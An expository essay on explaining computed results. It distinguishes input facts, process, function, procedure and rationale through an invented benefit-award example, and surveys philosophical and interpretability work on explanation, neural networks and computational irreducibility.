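# Explaining computed outputs: input facts and the process that turns them into results

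## Inputs, process and result in a small calculation

A computed result, such as a tax bill or a credit score, depends on the facts that went into the computation and the process that turned them into the result. People who ask for an explanation may be missing either one. Some suspect a wrong fact, perhaps an old address or somebody else's debt. Others accept every fact but cannot see how the number follows. Philosophers, computer scientists, psychologists and courts have all worked on this second difficulty, often under different names. It is worst where nobody wrote the process down, as with most current artificial intelligence.

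In an invented example, a claimant earns 900 a month and pays 500 in rent, and the benefits office awards her 140 a month. Its letter lists her earnings and rent correctly, but she cannot see how the office got 140. Subtracting her rent from her earnings gives 400, which does not explain the award. The amount of the award is the only thing in the letter she did not already know. If the office had recorded her earnings wrongly, she could have caught the mistake by reading the letter.

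### Three rules that give 140

Suppose the office follows Rule A, under which the award is the rent minus 60% of any earnings above 300. She earns 900, which is 600 above the threshold, and 60% of 600 is 360. Her rent is 500, so her award is 500 − 360 = 140.

Rule B does not use rent. The award is 680 minus 60% of earnings. Here 60% of 900 is 540, so the award is again 140.

Rule C pays 28% of rent to anyone who earns under 1,000. Her rent is 500, so she gets 140, the same award for the third time. Her earnings matter only because they are below the limit.

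Everything the claimant knows fits all three rules and any number of others. To tell them apart, she needs to know what results they give for other input figures.

| Earnings | Rent | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 500 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 950 | 500 | 110 | 110 | 140 |
| 200 | 500 | 500 | 560 | 140 |
| 900 | 600 | 240 | 140 | 168 |

She cannot plan for a change in her earnings or rent from the two inputs and the answer alone, because the three rules treat such changes differently. If she takes an extra shift and earns 950, her award falls by 30 under Rule A or Rule B, leaving her 20 better off. Under Rule C she keeps the whole 50, but a few more shifts would bring her to 1,000 and cost her the entire award. A rent increase of 100 raises her award by 100 under Rule A and by 28 under Rule C, but does not change it under Rule B.

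### Input facts, process, function, procedure, trace

The *input facts* are the data that a computation receives on one occasion, which here are earnings of 900 and rent of 500. The *process* is whatever turns the input facts into the result, whether that is a rule on paper, a computer program or a trained network. The 300 and the 60% in Rule A belong to the process, even if a programmer keeps them in a settings file for the program to read, because they are the same for every claimant and would not normally appear in the letter about her own circumstances.

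A *function* is the pairing of every possible input with its output, whatever steps produce it. A *procedure* is the particular steps by which someone or something computes a function. Rules A and B show why two words are necessary. If rent stays at 500 and earnings (E) are above 300, then Rule A gives

500 − 0.6 × (E − 300) = 500 − 0.6E + 180 = 680 − 0.6E,

which is Rule B. Within that range the two rules are one function, and nobody could tell them apart by comparing awards, however many awards they collected. The procedures still differ, since a clerk following Rule A subtracts 300 first and a clerk following Rule B never does. Outside that range the functions differ too, as the last two rows of the table show. Rule C is another matter. With rent at 500, it agrees with Rule A at earnings of exactly 900 and at no other figure under 1,000, so its agreement in this claimant's case is a coincidence.

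Mathematicians have long used the word "function" both for a set of input-output pairs and for a rule for getting from input to output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) illustrates the difference with "add one" and "add two, then subtract one". These give the same set of pairs but are arguably different rules, because they involve different operations.

How different two procedures are depends on how finely one describes their steps. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others exactly. One version repeatedly subtracts, while the other takes the remainder after division. For 900 and 500, both arrive at 100, the first after six subtractions and the second after three remainders. Every program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder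 version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is not true, because a program can find remainders in other ways. Seiller concludes that procedures cannot be neatly sorted into "the same" and "different", because a looser description covers several more detailed ones. Likewise, "take 60% of 600" in Rule A does not specify whether the clerk multiplies by 0.6 or divides by five and triples the result.

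Some changes to the steps do change the function. Britain's Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, works much like Rule A. According to the government's page *Universal Credit*, the payment goes down by 55p for every £1 of wages. Claimants who are responsible for a child, or whose disability or health condition affects their ability to work, can first earn an allowance without losing anything. The allowance is £427 a month if they get help with housing costs and £710 in most other cases. Under the official guidance, *Work Allowance and Earnings Taper rate*, the allowance comes off before the percentage applies. Reversing that order changes the result. If the clerk in the invented office took 60% of the full 900 and then subtracted 300, the deduction would be 240 and the award 260.

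A *trace* is a record of the steps and intermediate values of one run. Seiller describes a single computation similarly, as a sequence of states that starts from one particular input, whereas the program covers every input. For this claimant, a trace of Rule A would show that earnings of 900 less 300 leave 600, that 60% of 600 is 360, and that rent of 500 less 360 is 140. From this trace she can check the arithmetic and rule out Rules B and C as the steps the office took.

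The trace contains the number 300, but 300 is also a third of her earnings and three-fifths of her rent. Unless the trace identifies 300 as a fixed allowance, she cannot tell whether it would stay the same next month. The trace covers only one case, so she would have to see more cases or read the rule itself to learn how the 300 is set.

### Why 60%?

Suppose the office gives her Rule A in full. She can then work out her award for any earnings and rent, but she can't learn from these calculations why the rate is 60% and not 50%. For that she needs a *rationale*, which is the reason the process is as it is, as distinct from what it does. Perhaps the designers wanted people to keep a good part of what they earn, and 60% was the lowest rate the budget allowed.

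This question also arises with real benefits. Ministers had cut the Universal Credit taper rate from 65% to 63% before *The Universal Credit (Work Allowance and Taper) (Amendment) Regulations 2021* (2021) cut it to 55%. The amendment replaces one number with another, so a claimant who has read it can compute her new payment to the penny without knowing why the rate was set at 55%.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to distinguish what a device computes, how it does so, and why that computation is appropriate. The register performs addition, which pairs any two numbers with a third. It might do this with ordinary decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying. The same steps could be carried out by wires and transistors or by a child doing sums in their head. Marr explains why the register adds prices rather than multiplying them by listing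 conditions that shoppers consider fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether shoppers split them into two piles and pay for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. He points out that these conditions define addition, so addition is the appropriate operation.

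Marr placed both the "what" and the "why" at the most abstract of his three levels of description, which has led some readers to conflate them. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) argues that the "why" has a separate explanatory role, which is to show that the function suits the task.

The cash register is unusual because anyone who accepts the conditions in its rationale must accept addition. No comparable rationale singles out 60%. The wish to reward work conflicts with the wish to limit spending, and reasonable people who share both could settle on 55% or 63%. The rationale for a rule like this is partly a record of who decided and what they were trying to achieve. It can be a bad rationale even when the office applies the rule without error.

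### This award and awards in general

"Why did I get 140?" and "How does the office work out awards?" are different questions. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, draws the corresponding line for AI systems. An explanation of functionality concerns the general logic by which a system gets from inputs to outputs, while an explanation of behaviour concerns how or why one output arose. Researchers often call explanations of a whole system "global" and explanations of particular outputs "local". (Mittelstadt also uses the word "rationale", but for the grounds on which a system reached a decision, which here would be part of the process.)

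An answer to the particular question can be much shorter than an answer to the general one. Mittelstadt notes that one may explain a single output without setting out every relationship inside the model; a decisive input may be enough. If the claimant wants to know why she did not get her full rent, "because you earn more than 300" is enough, though it will not let her predict next month's award. Someone can also have the general answer but lack the particular one, for instance if she owns the rule book but has never applied it to her own figures. Under Rule A, working out the particular answer takes a minute's arithmetic, but it can take far more work when the process has thousands of branches or millions of multiplications.

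### When training sets the numbers

Somebody chose the 300 and the 60% in Rule A. A *learned model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote, so nobody chooses such numbers one by one.

Suppose the benefit office has lost its rule book but kept thousands of old cases, all with earnings above 300 and each with its earnings, rent and award. A programmer guesses that the award is rent times one number, plus earnings times another, plus a third. She starts with arbitrary values. The computer works out the award for an old case, compares it with the award the office paid, and slightly adjusts each of the three numbers in the direction that shrinks the error. After enough repetitions the numbers settle at 1, −0.6 and 180. The model then computes rent minus 60% of earnings plus 180, which matches Rule A on every old case.

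The figure of 300 appears nowhere in it. Training produced the right function for those cases, but through a procedure that no one at the office ever used. The model also fails on inputs that the old cases did not cover. For earnings of 200 and rent of 500, it gives 560, while Rule A gives 500.

The model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. Most current AI uses far more of them, arranged in a neural network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes such a network as layers of connected nodes that pass information forward, each layer transforming what it receives. Each weight is the strength of one connection. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of nodes and the operations they perform. The weights and architecture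 together turn an input into an output, so they are a process in the same sense as Rule A. The user's question or photograph supplies the input facts.

The distinction between function and procedure also applies to neural networks. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) compares the difference between an algorithm and the function it computes to the difference between a network's parameters and the function they realise. Two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input.

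Even a small network is hard to interpret. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) worked with a network of 253 parameters that steers a tractor. Twenty times a second, it takes in the path ahead and the state of the steering and outputs a steering command. He compares each weight to a knob that an optimiser turns very slightly, millions of times, and writes that at the end no one can explain why a single number has its value. An official asked "why 60%?" might at least cite a policy, whereas the usual answer for a trained weight is that this value, along with all the others, made the errors smaller.

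In November 2026, researchers at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" for having a large language model write a network's weights directly, without training that network. Oksanen had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable do this for the tractor, starting with all weights at zero and allowing a small number of simulated trials. Both models produced controllers that steered the real tractor, and the designs were sparse and followed a classical engineering layout. A network written this way can come with stated reasons for its weights. Nearly all the models people use still get their weights from training.

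*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can know a network's weights and architecture exactly, compute its output for any input, and still not understand it. Their position is stranger than the claimant's, since she could understand the rule if somebody showed it to her.

### Different kinds of evidence

Research on explaining computed results uses several kinds of evidence. The three rules above prove by argument alone that the inputs and output do not determine the process, but they don't show how often this causes people problems in practice. Engineers have built tools that record where an output came from, which shows that such a record is possible and roughly what resources it requires. Researchers also test whether a proposed explanation is true of a learned model by changing an input or an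 internal part and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Only experiments with people can measure whether an explanation helps them. An experimenter could give the claimant Rule A, a trace or a bare list of inputs, and ask her to predict her award at earnings of 950. Such experiments usually involve simplified tasks and participants with little at stake. Deployed systems involve real decisions, with real secrecy, deadlines and lawyers, but nobody has arranged the cases to allow a comparison with and without an explanation.

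## Philosophical accounts of facts, rules and causes

Philosophers of science asked what an explanation must contain long before anyone asked this about computers. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Part of this explanation describes the particular case, a glass tube partly filled with mercury and placed in hot water. The rest consists of general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together these statements entail that the mercury will fall and then rise.

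Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). The result must follow logically from true, testable premises, including at least one general law that the derivation needs. In the benefit example, the particular conditions are earnings of 900 and rent of 500, Rule A serves as the law, and an award of 140 follows. The two figures alone do not entail 140, and neither does Rule A alone, which gives an award only once somebody supplies the figures.

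In the formal version of the model, the result must follow from the theory and the facts together but not from the facts alone. Without that restriction, "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed", together with the law of gravitation, would explain why Mary is blonde. The claimant's letter has the same flaw if she reads it as an explanation, because it lists 900, 500 and 140 and so entails 140 just by including it.

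Requiring an explanation to be true rules out some rules that fit her case. Rule C also yields 140 from her figures, but it explains nothing if the office does not use it. Hempel and Oppenheim would call it a potential explanation. But the truth requirement does not distinguish Rule A from Rule B in the range where they compute the same function. A sound explanation in the 1948 sense can therefore cite the function without describing the procedure.

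Hempel and Oppenheim also held that a fully adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known it beforehand. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at speed" does not meet this demanding standard, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright. "You did not get your full rent because you earn more than 300" comes closer, but it does not give enough information to predict the result of 140.

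### Triggers and arrangements

A derivation uses both the rule and the figures as premises. Causal accounts treat them differently, because the rule is already in place when the figures are supplied. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* comes before an effect and regularly brings it about, while a *structuring cause* makes the trigger produce that effect. Moving a computer's mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Likewise, the claimant's reported earnings and rent trigger the award of 140, and Rule A, as the office applies it, is the structuring cause.

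Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens when the day gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. This is the triggering explanation. Even a version that tracked every electron would not explain why someone wired the thermostat to the door. The reason may have been to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

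These answers give a rationale, whereas Dretske's mouse example cites the current hardware and programming. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, takes the structuring cause to lie in the past. He writes that a household thermostat switches on the heater and not the washing machine because of something a person once did. "Structuring cause" can therefore mean the process itself or the events that produced it. Those events often involve the designers' reasons, so the process, the events and the reasons need to be distinguished. Ludwig imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes and points out that we could still explain what he does by his reasons. Ludwig is criticizing Dretske's theory of human action, but the example also applies to software. A copy of the office's program created by accident would compute the same award by the same steps, and a programmer could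 explain those steps without referring to the program's history.

Ludwig also observes that a structuring cause is itself the triggering cause of the arrangement. If a programmer changes the 60% in Rule A to 50%, her edit is the triggering cause of the change in the program and a structuring cause of every award that follows. This claimant would then get 200.

### The case for leaving the rule out

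On one view, the claimant had already learned from the letter why she got 140. The philosopher Bradford Skow defends this view in his 2016 book *Reasons Why*. According to a review by Pincock (2017), Skow holds that the reasons why an event occurs are always its causes or its grounds. A ground makes up the event rather than causing it, as a change in the average energy of the molecules in a room makes up a change in the room's temperature.

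Laws are neither causes nor grounds. Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, considers a rock that he drops from one metre and that lands at 4.4 metres per second. A law relates the speed *s* to the height *d* and the strength of gravity *g*:

s = √(2dg) = √(2 × 1 × 9.8) ≈ 4.4.

In Skow's view, the one-metre drop is a reason why the rock landed at that speed. The law is a reason why the drop is a reason, which he calls a second-level reason. He argues that something can be a second-level reason without being a reason why the event itself happened. In his example, Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. Joan's catch is a reason why the window stayed whole. Jill's throw is a reason why the catch is a reason, but it is not a reason why the window stayed whole.

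Skow gives as good a philosophical defence as any of explaining results by their inputs. He suggests that philosophers have included laws among the reasons for events because they confuse answering a question with responding to it well. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, "No, he's sick" is a good response, but only "no" answers her question. The rest answers the question she would have asked next. Likewise, when someone asks about the rock and is told both the height and the law, the law answers a follow-up question. Applied to the benefit office, this account makes the earnings and the rent the reasons why the award was 140, and Rule A only the reason why those figures count.

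The defence is limited, because Skow does not recommend leaving out the law. He discusses R. A. Fisher's explanation of why there are nearly as many men as women. Whenever one sex is scarce, parents who tend to have children of that sex will have more grandchildren, so the numbers move back towards equality. Skow thinks the reason for today's ratio is merely that the population was never all male or all female. But he grants that nobody would believe this without Fisher's account of why it is the reason, and that a good response must include that account. By the same standard, a good letter to the claimant would include Rule A.

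Lawler (2019), in *Levels of reasons why and answers to why questions*, accepts the two levels for the sake of argument but denies that answers contain only first-level reasons. A rescuer who explains how he saved someone might say that he jumped in, swam five metres, grabbed her and brought her ashore. "I swam five metres" is part of that answer, even though it would not answer the question by itself. Lawler adds that if a why-question asks what an event depends on, the law belongs in the answer, because the rock's speed depends on the law as well as on the height. Pincock defends the philosopher James Woodward, whom Skow also criticises. For Woodward, one event causes another only where some further fact, such as a regularity, connects them, so the regularity belongs in the reason. Pincock thinks this is a real disagreement rather than a confusion, and does not know how to settle it.

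The benefit rule raises a difficulty that the falling rock does not, because Skow's argument concerns laws of nature, which nobody installs. He treats the oxygen in a room differently from a law. The oxygen helps explain why striking a match made it light, and it is also itself a reason why the match lit. A program in an office computer resembles the oxygen, since somebody put it there and the award would have been different without it. Even a reader who agrees with Skow about natural laws can count the office's adoption of Rule A among the reasons why the claimant got 140.

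### The rule as one more input

If the rule is one of the reasons, perhaps the office could list it as a third input fact, next to the earnings and the rent. Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and was also a logician, published a dialogue in the journal *Mind* in 1895 that shows the trouble with this. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss a short proof:

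- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and he challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write C down as a third premise, but he still wants to know why he must accept Z. Achilles then offers D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and they need E. When the narrator of *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

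Each time Achilles writes down the rule that would take him to the conclusion, Z, the rule becomes another premise, and he needs a further rule for using it. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody replied to the paradox in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

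Writing rules down is still useful. If the office prints Rule A in its letter, a claimant who can subtract and take percentages can work out her award, because she already knows how to follow a rule. If she did not know how, another line telling her to apply Rule A to the figures above would not help her.

Programmers run into the same limit. An *interpreter* is a program that takes another program as data and carries it out. Suppose the benefit office has two machines. The old one can only apply Rule A, so a clerk types 900 and 500 and gets 140. The new one evaluates any formula, so Rule A is part of the input instead of the process. The clerk types 900, 500 and "rent − 0.6 × (earnings − 300)", and again gets 140.

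The new machine still has a process, which consists of its conventions for reading formulas. It works out brackets first and multiplies before it subtracts. A machine that did the brackets first but otherwise went from left to right would subtract 0.6 from 500, multiply the remaining 499.4 by 600, and award the claimant 299,640, even though it received the same three inputs. If *p* is the program, *x* the data and *U* the interpreter, the result is *U*(*p*, *x*). A different interpreter *V* can give a different result from the same *p* and *x*, so the program and the data alone do not determine the result.

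Someone could also write *U* as a program and give it to a third machine, but then the result would depend on how that machine interprets *U*. In practice the chain soon ends in a chip, where voltages switch transistors and there is no further text to interpret. Listing the process as an input works well enough when everyone already knows the interpreter, as most readers of the office's formula do.

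### Where the line falls

Since a program can be process on one machine and input on another, the line between process and input depends on the question. A user who wants to know how different wording would have changed a chatbot's answer holds the weights fixed and varies the prompt, so the weights are part of the process. An engineer who wants to know why last month's version answered the same prompt differently holds the prompt and the architecture fixed and compares two sets of weights, so for her the weights are input. The software also treats the weights as data, loading them from a file of numbers. Similarly, the allowance of 300 in Rule A is part of the process for a claimant, but an input for an auditor comparing two offices with different allowances.

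The choice is not arbitrary. Once someone has said what may vary and what stays fixed, the line is settled.

Hempel and Oppenheim's own examples do not separate cleanly into input facts and process. One is a collapse in American cotton prices in 1946, which newspapers traced to a large speculator in New Orleans who had begun to sell. The law in this explanation is some version of supply and demand. The particular conditions include the way the cotton exchanges operate, which a trader might well call the process. Hempel and Oppenheim also note that Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with two particular facts, the mass and radius of the earth. The figure 9.8 in Skow's formula depends on those facts, so it would be different on the moon, where the same one-metre drop ends at about 1.8 metres per second.

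Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts explanations of machine learning by what they explain and what they use to explain it. For example, someone might use a trained model to explain a single prediction, or use the model and its training procedure to explain the function it computes. An explanation of a decision may need facts about how the model works, so Räz warns against the common inference that these facts are irrelevant to people affected by the decision who have no interest in the model for its own sake.

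### Are neural networks already explainable?

If weights can serve as laws, full explanations of a network's outputs may already exist. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that they do. They apply four standard accounts of explanation to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in a hospital its choice among four categories matched the experts' assessments 90% of the time.

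| Account | How it explains | Applied to the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Derives the result from laws and particular facts | Weights and architecture serve as laws, pixel values as facts |
| Inductive-statistical | Shows that the result was probable | Training procedure and data make accurate outputs probable |
| Causal-mechanical | Traces the causal processes and interactions behind the result | Signals pass between nodes and layers |
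| New mechanist | Identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the result | Nodes and layers turn an image into a classification |

Their central claim is that complexity makes no difference to any of these. If a classification follows from one law, it also follows from a thousand smaller laws that jointly entail that law, because a long deduction is still a deduction. A complex explanation may be worse or harder to understand, but it remains an explanation. Making a network *interpretable* is then the separate task of turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand.

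The deductive explanation, as they state it, lists the network's output value among the facts about the image, although it should derive that value. The facts alone then entail the result, as in Mary's case. This flaw is easy to fix by removing the output value from the facts, since the derivation works without it.

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya replies that complexity does matter on a fifth account, that of the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Kitcher holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws provide one such pattern. Physicists fill in masses, positions and velocities, and derive the orbits of planets, the flight of a cannonball and the tides from the same few premises. The pattern must be strict about what can fill its gaps, because it would not unify the phenomena if anything could. Prasetya finds the mammogram network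 strict, since only numbers that stand for pixels can fill its gaps. But the network performs one narrow task, and if every weight is a premise, it has an enormous number of premises.

That count depends on whether Prasetya treats the weights as part of the pattern or as values that fill it. Newton's pattern leaves gaps for masses, so the network's pattern could leave gaps for weights. It would then consist of a few repeated operations and cover every task for which people train networks of that design. But the pattern would also be less strict, because with suitable weights it could yield all sorts of classifications, good and bad, so it would explain little about this one. Prasetya's conclusion holds for the mammogram network unless somebody derives its weights from a smaller set of principles, a possibility that Prasetya leaves open.

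In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects the whole strategy, including Erasmus and Brunet's later answer to Prasetya, which he thinks depends on their deductive account. He calls the claim that opaque systems are explainable "either trivial or false". He argues that it is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output.

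One of Páez's grounds is that nobody can verify the weights in the layers between input and output, because many different settings would perform about equally well. That is a good reason not to infer a network's weights from its behaviour, but the developers don't need to infer them because they have the file that contains them. The objection applies to outsiders when a company keeps its weights secret.

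He also argues that a trained network contains nothing general enough to be a law, because its weights are particular facts about one artefact. Hempel and Oppenheim had a similar worry about the statement "Every apple in this basket is red", which may be true but does not explain why any one of the apples is red. Unlike that statement, the network's function covers images that nobody has taken yet. Still, a statement of what the network computes mentions a particular object, and Hempel and Oppenheim allow this in a law only if the law follows from fundamental laws that mention none. The statement about the network fails that test. Galileo's law fails it too, since no one can derive 9.8 from Newton's laws without adding the mass and radius of the earth, yet Hempel and Oppenheim call it a law. So if Páez's objection defeats the explanation of the mammogram, it also defeats the textbook explanation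 of the rock's speed.

Páez regards talk of causes inside a network as mere analogy, because nodes exchange numbers rather than physical quantities. That is true of the network as mathematics, though a run on a computer is a physical process. Páez accepts this but doubts that anyone could match events in the hardware to the mathematical operations. However, engineers build that match into the chip by making certain voltage patterns stand for certain numbers. A programmer can stop a run, change one stored number and see whether the output changes. Erasmus and colleagues take the hardware for granted and describe nodes and layers rather than individual transistors.

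Páez's argument about the statistical account is stronger. Hempel designed that account to explain single events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain the network's overall accuracy. A patient can know that the network is usually right without knowing why it put her mammogram in the densest category.

He is also right that accounts of single events don't explain how the network works in general. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they could not extend their formal definition to general laws. Kepler's laws of planetary motion can be derived from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law about gases, but this explains Kepler's laws only by themselves, and Hempel and Oppenheim had no criterion to exclude such a derivation. A printout of all the weights, offered as an account of how the network works, is nearly as circular.

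Argument can establish that pixel values alone do not entail a classification, and that pixel values, weights and architecture together do, if the machine carries out the operations correctly. Researchers can find out whether a few principles underlie the mammogram network's weights only by examining the network. Finding out whether a doctor could use the full derivation also requires an experiment, although arithmetic gives some idea. At one multiplication a second, she would need about eleven and a half days without a break to do a million of them.

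## How someone can know every input and still not understand the result

The sociologist Jenna Burrell wrote in 2016 that people who receive a machine-learning system's classification rarely have any concrete sense of how or why it followed from the inputs. Beisbart (2021) quotes her in *Opacity thought through* to support his own account of the problem. These people may also know only some of the inputs, or none. The claimant in the benefit example knows hers but could still fail to understand the award of 140 for any of three reasons. The office may not have told her the rule, or she may have the rule but not have applied it to her figures. If the rule were far more complicated, she could also have every step in front of her and be unable to take them in.

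### Missing the process

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make the knowledge of the person asking part of their definition of explanation, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim's definition does not mention that person. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If she knows what asbestos does to the lungs but nothing about Johansson's career, the answer is that he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. If she already knows about his job, she needs to learn about the connection between asbestos fibres and lung cancer instead.

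Halpern and Pearl would put that connection in a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that state how each one depends on others. Rule A is an equation of this kind. A person who is unsure about the facts or the equations regards several situations as possible, where a situation is a model together with particular facts. An explanation then has two parts, some facts and some information about the model, and it must meet four conditions:

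1. The result holds in every situation the person regards as possible, so she is in no doubt about what she is asking about.
2. In every such situation that fits both parts of the explanation, the facts in it are a cause of the result.
3. The explanation contains nothing that it could do without.
4. The facts in it are true in some of the situations she regards as possible and false in others, so she did not already know them.

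A cause is, roughly, something without which the result would not have occurred. This test needs an adjustment when there is a backup cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead. Her throw still counts as a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without her throw.

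An analyst can also hold some factors fixed to separate the routes by which an input affects a result. Halpern and Pass imagine that an applicant's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through salary and through the lender's prejudice about who repays. If an analyst changes only the gender and holds the lender's view of the applicant's reliability fixed, any change in the decision must come through salary. An analyst who knew only the applicant's details and the decision couldn't separate the two routes.

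Halpern and Pearl's wording of the fourth condition does not fit their own example. Someone who knows that Johansson worked with asbestos rules out every situation in which he did not. No explanation that cites his job can therefore meet the condition for her, even if it also tells her what asbestos does. For the same reason, the figures 900 and 500 together with Rule A would not explain the claimant's award. Requiring only that the explanation as a whole be new to the person would fix this, because new information about the model would then be enough. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) relaxes the condition differently, by letting facts that the person already knew count as a "trivial" explanation.

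The third condition is harder to get around. Suppose the claimant is sure that the office uses Rule A, B or C. Under each rule, different earnings could have changed her award, so she can tell that her earnings were a cause without knowing which rule the office uses. The explanation then doesn't need information about the rule. But she wanted to know how 900 and 500 lead to 140, and for that she needs the equation.

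### Having the process but not the result

Now suppose the office has sent her Rule A but she has not yet done the calculation. In one sense she has nothing left to learn, because 140 follows from what she knows. In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) asks why anyone computes if the program and the data already imply the output. The obvious answer is that people compute to gain information, but logicians have long had trouble saying what a deduction adds to its premises. They call this problem the scandal of deduction, and it applies to computation because every computation can take the form of a deduction. A common principle in the logic of knowledge makes the problem worse by implying that people know everything that follows from what they know, which Abramsky calls "patently untrue".

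His answer is that the claimant has *implicit* knowledge of her award before she works it out and *explicit* knowledge afterwards. "500 − 0.6 × (900 − 300)" and "140" stand for the same number, but the first is a way to calculate it and the second is a figure she can compare with her bills. Computing the second from the first takes steps and memory. Which form a person needs can depend on her purpose. Abramsky reports Yorick Wilks's suggestion that someone multiplying naturally goes from 3 × 5 to 15, whereas someone looking for prime factors wants to go from 15 to 3 × 5. Abramsky does not regard the puzzle as solved, because no established theory accounts for the information that computing adds.

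The result of a process can be hard to foresee even when the process fits in one sentence. One such process starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the number is 1. Starting from 27, the sequence begins 27, 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, 94, 47, 142, 71. The numbers rise and fall erratically, peak at 9,232 on the 77th step, and reach 1 on the 111th. Starting from 26 takes only 10 steps, and starting from 28 takes 18. Someone who knows the rule and the starting number 27 has all the information she needs to work out that the process takes 111 steps, but she would be very unlikely to guess it.

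Once she has done all three calculations, she can use one result to explain another. The path from 28 reaches 26 after eight steps, and 26 takes ten more, so 28 takes 18. The path from 27 does not meet the path from 26 until its 103rd step, so the same shortcut would save her only the last eight steps. If somebody asks her why 27 takes 111 steps, she can do little more than show them the trace.

Halpern asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is the calculation 62² + 23² = 3844 + 529 = 4373. A more general answer is that 4373 is prime and one more than a multiple of 4, since by a theorem of Fermat's every such prime is the sum of two squares. Halpern thinks the second answer is arguably better for people who know the theorem. But under the definition of explanation he developed with Pearl, neither answer can tell anyone anything new, because mathematical truths hold in every causal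 model and so everyone counts as knowing them. He therefore allows a person to consider a situation possible in which 4373 is not prime, although no such situation could exist.

### Shortcuts and irreducibility

Many long calculations have a shortcut. For example, we can work out that a million days after a Monday is a Tuesday without counting the days, because a million is one more than a multiple of seven. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so that nobody can find out what it will do much faster than by running it. He applies the idea to biology in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (2026).

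A short argument proves that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a predictor could take any program and any large number *n*, and work out in *n*/2 steps whether the program will have answered "yes" by step *n*. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and gives the opposite answer. This program needs only slightly more than *n*/2 steps, so it has answered by step *n*, and the prediction is wrong. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, is a precise version of this argument. However, the program is designed specifically to defeat the predictor, so the argument does not show that any familiar process is irreducible.

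Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, which starts from a single black square in a white row. The colour of each square in the next row depends on the three squares above it. The new square is black if the upper-left square is black and the other two are white, or if the upper-left square is white and at least one of the others is black. The colours down the middle column look like a series of coin tosses. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an enthusiast's web page, nobody has yet proved whether this column ever repeats. If it settled into a repeating pattern, anyone who knew the pattern could find the colour of the billionth square by division, using the remainder, without working out all the rows before it. A proof that Rule 30 is irreducible would have to exclude this possibility, so its irreducibility is still a conjecture.

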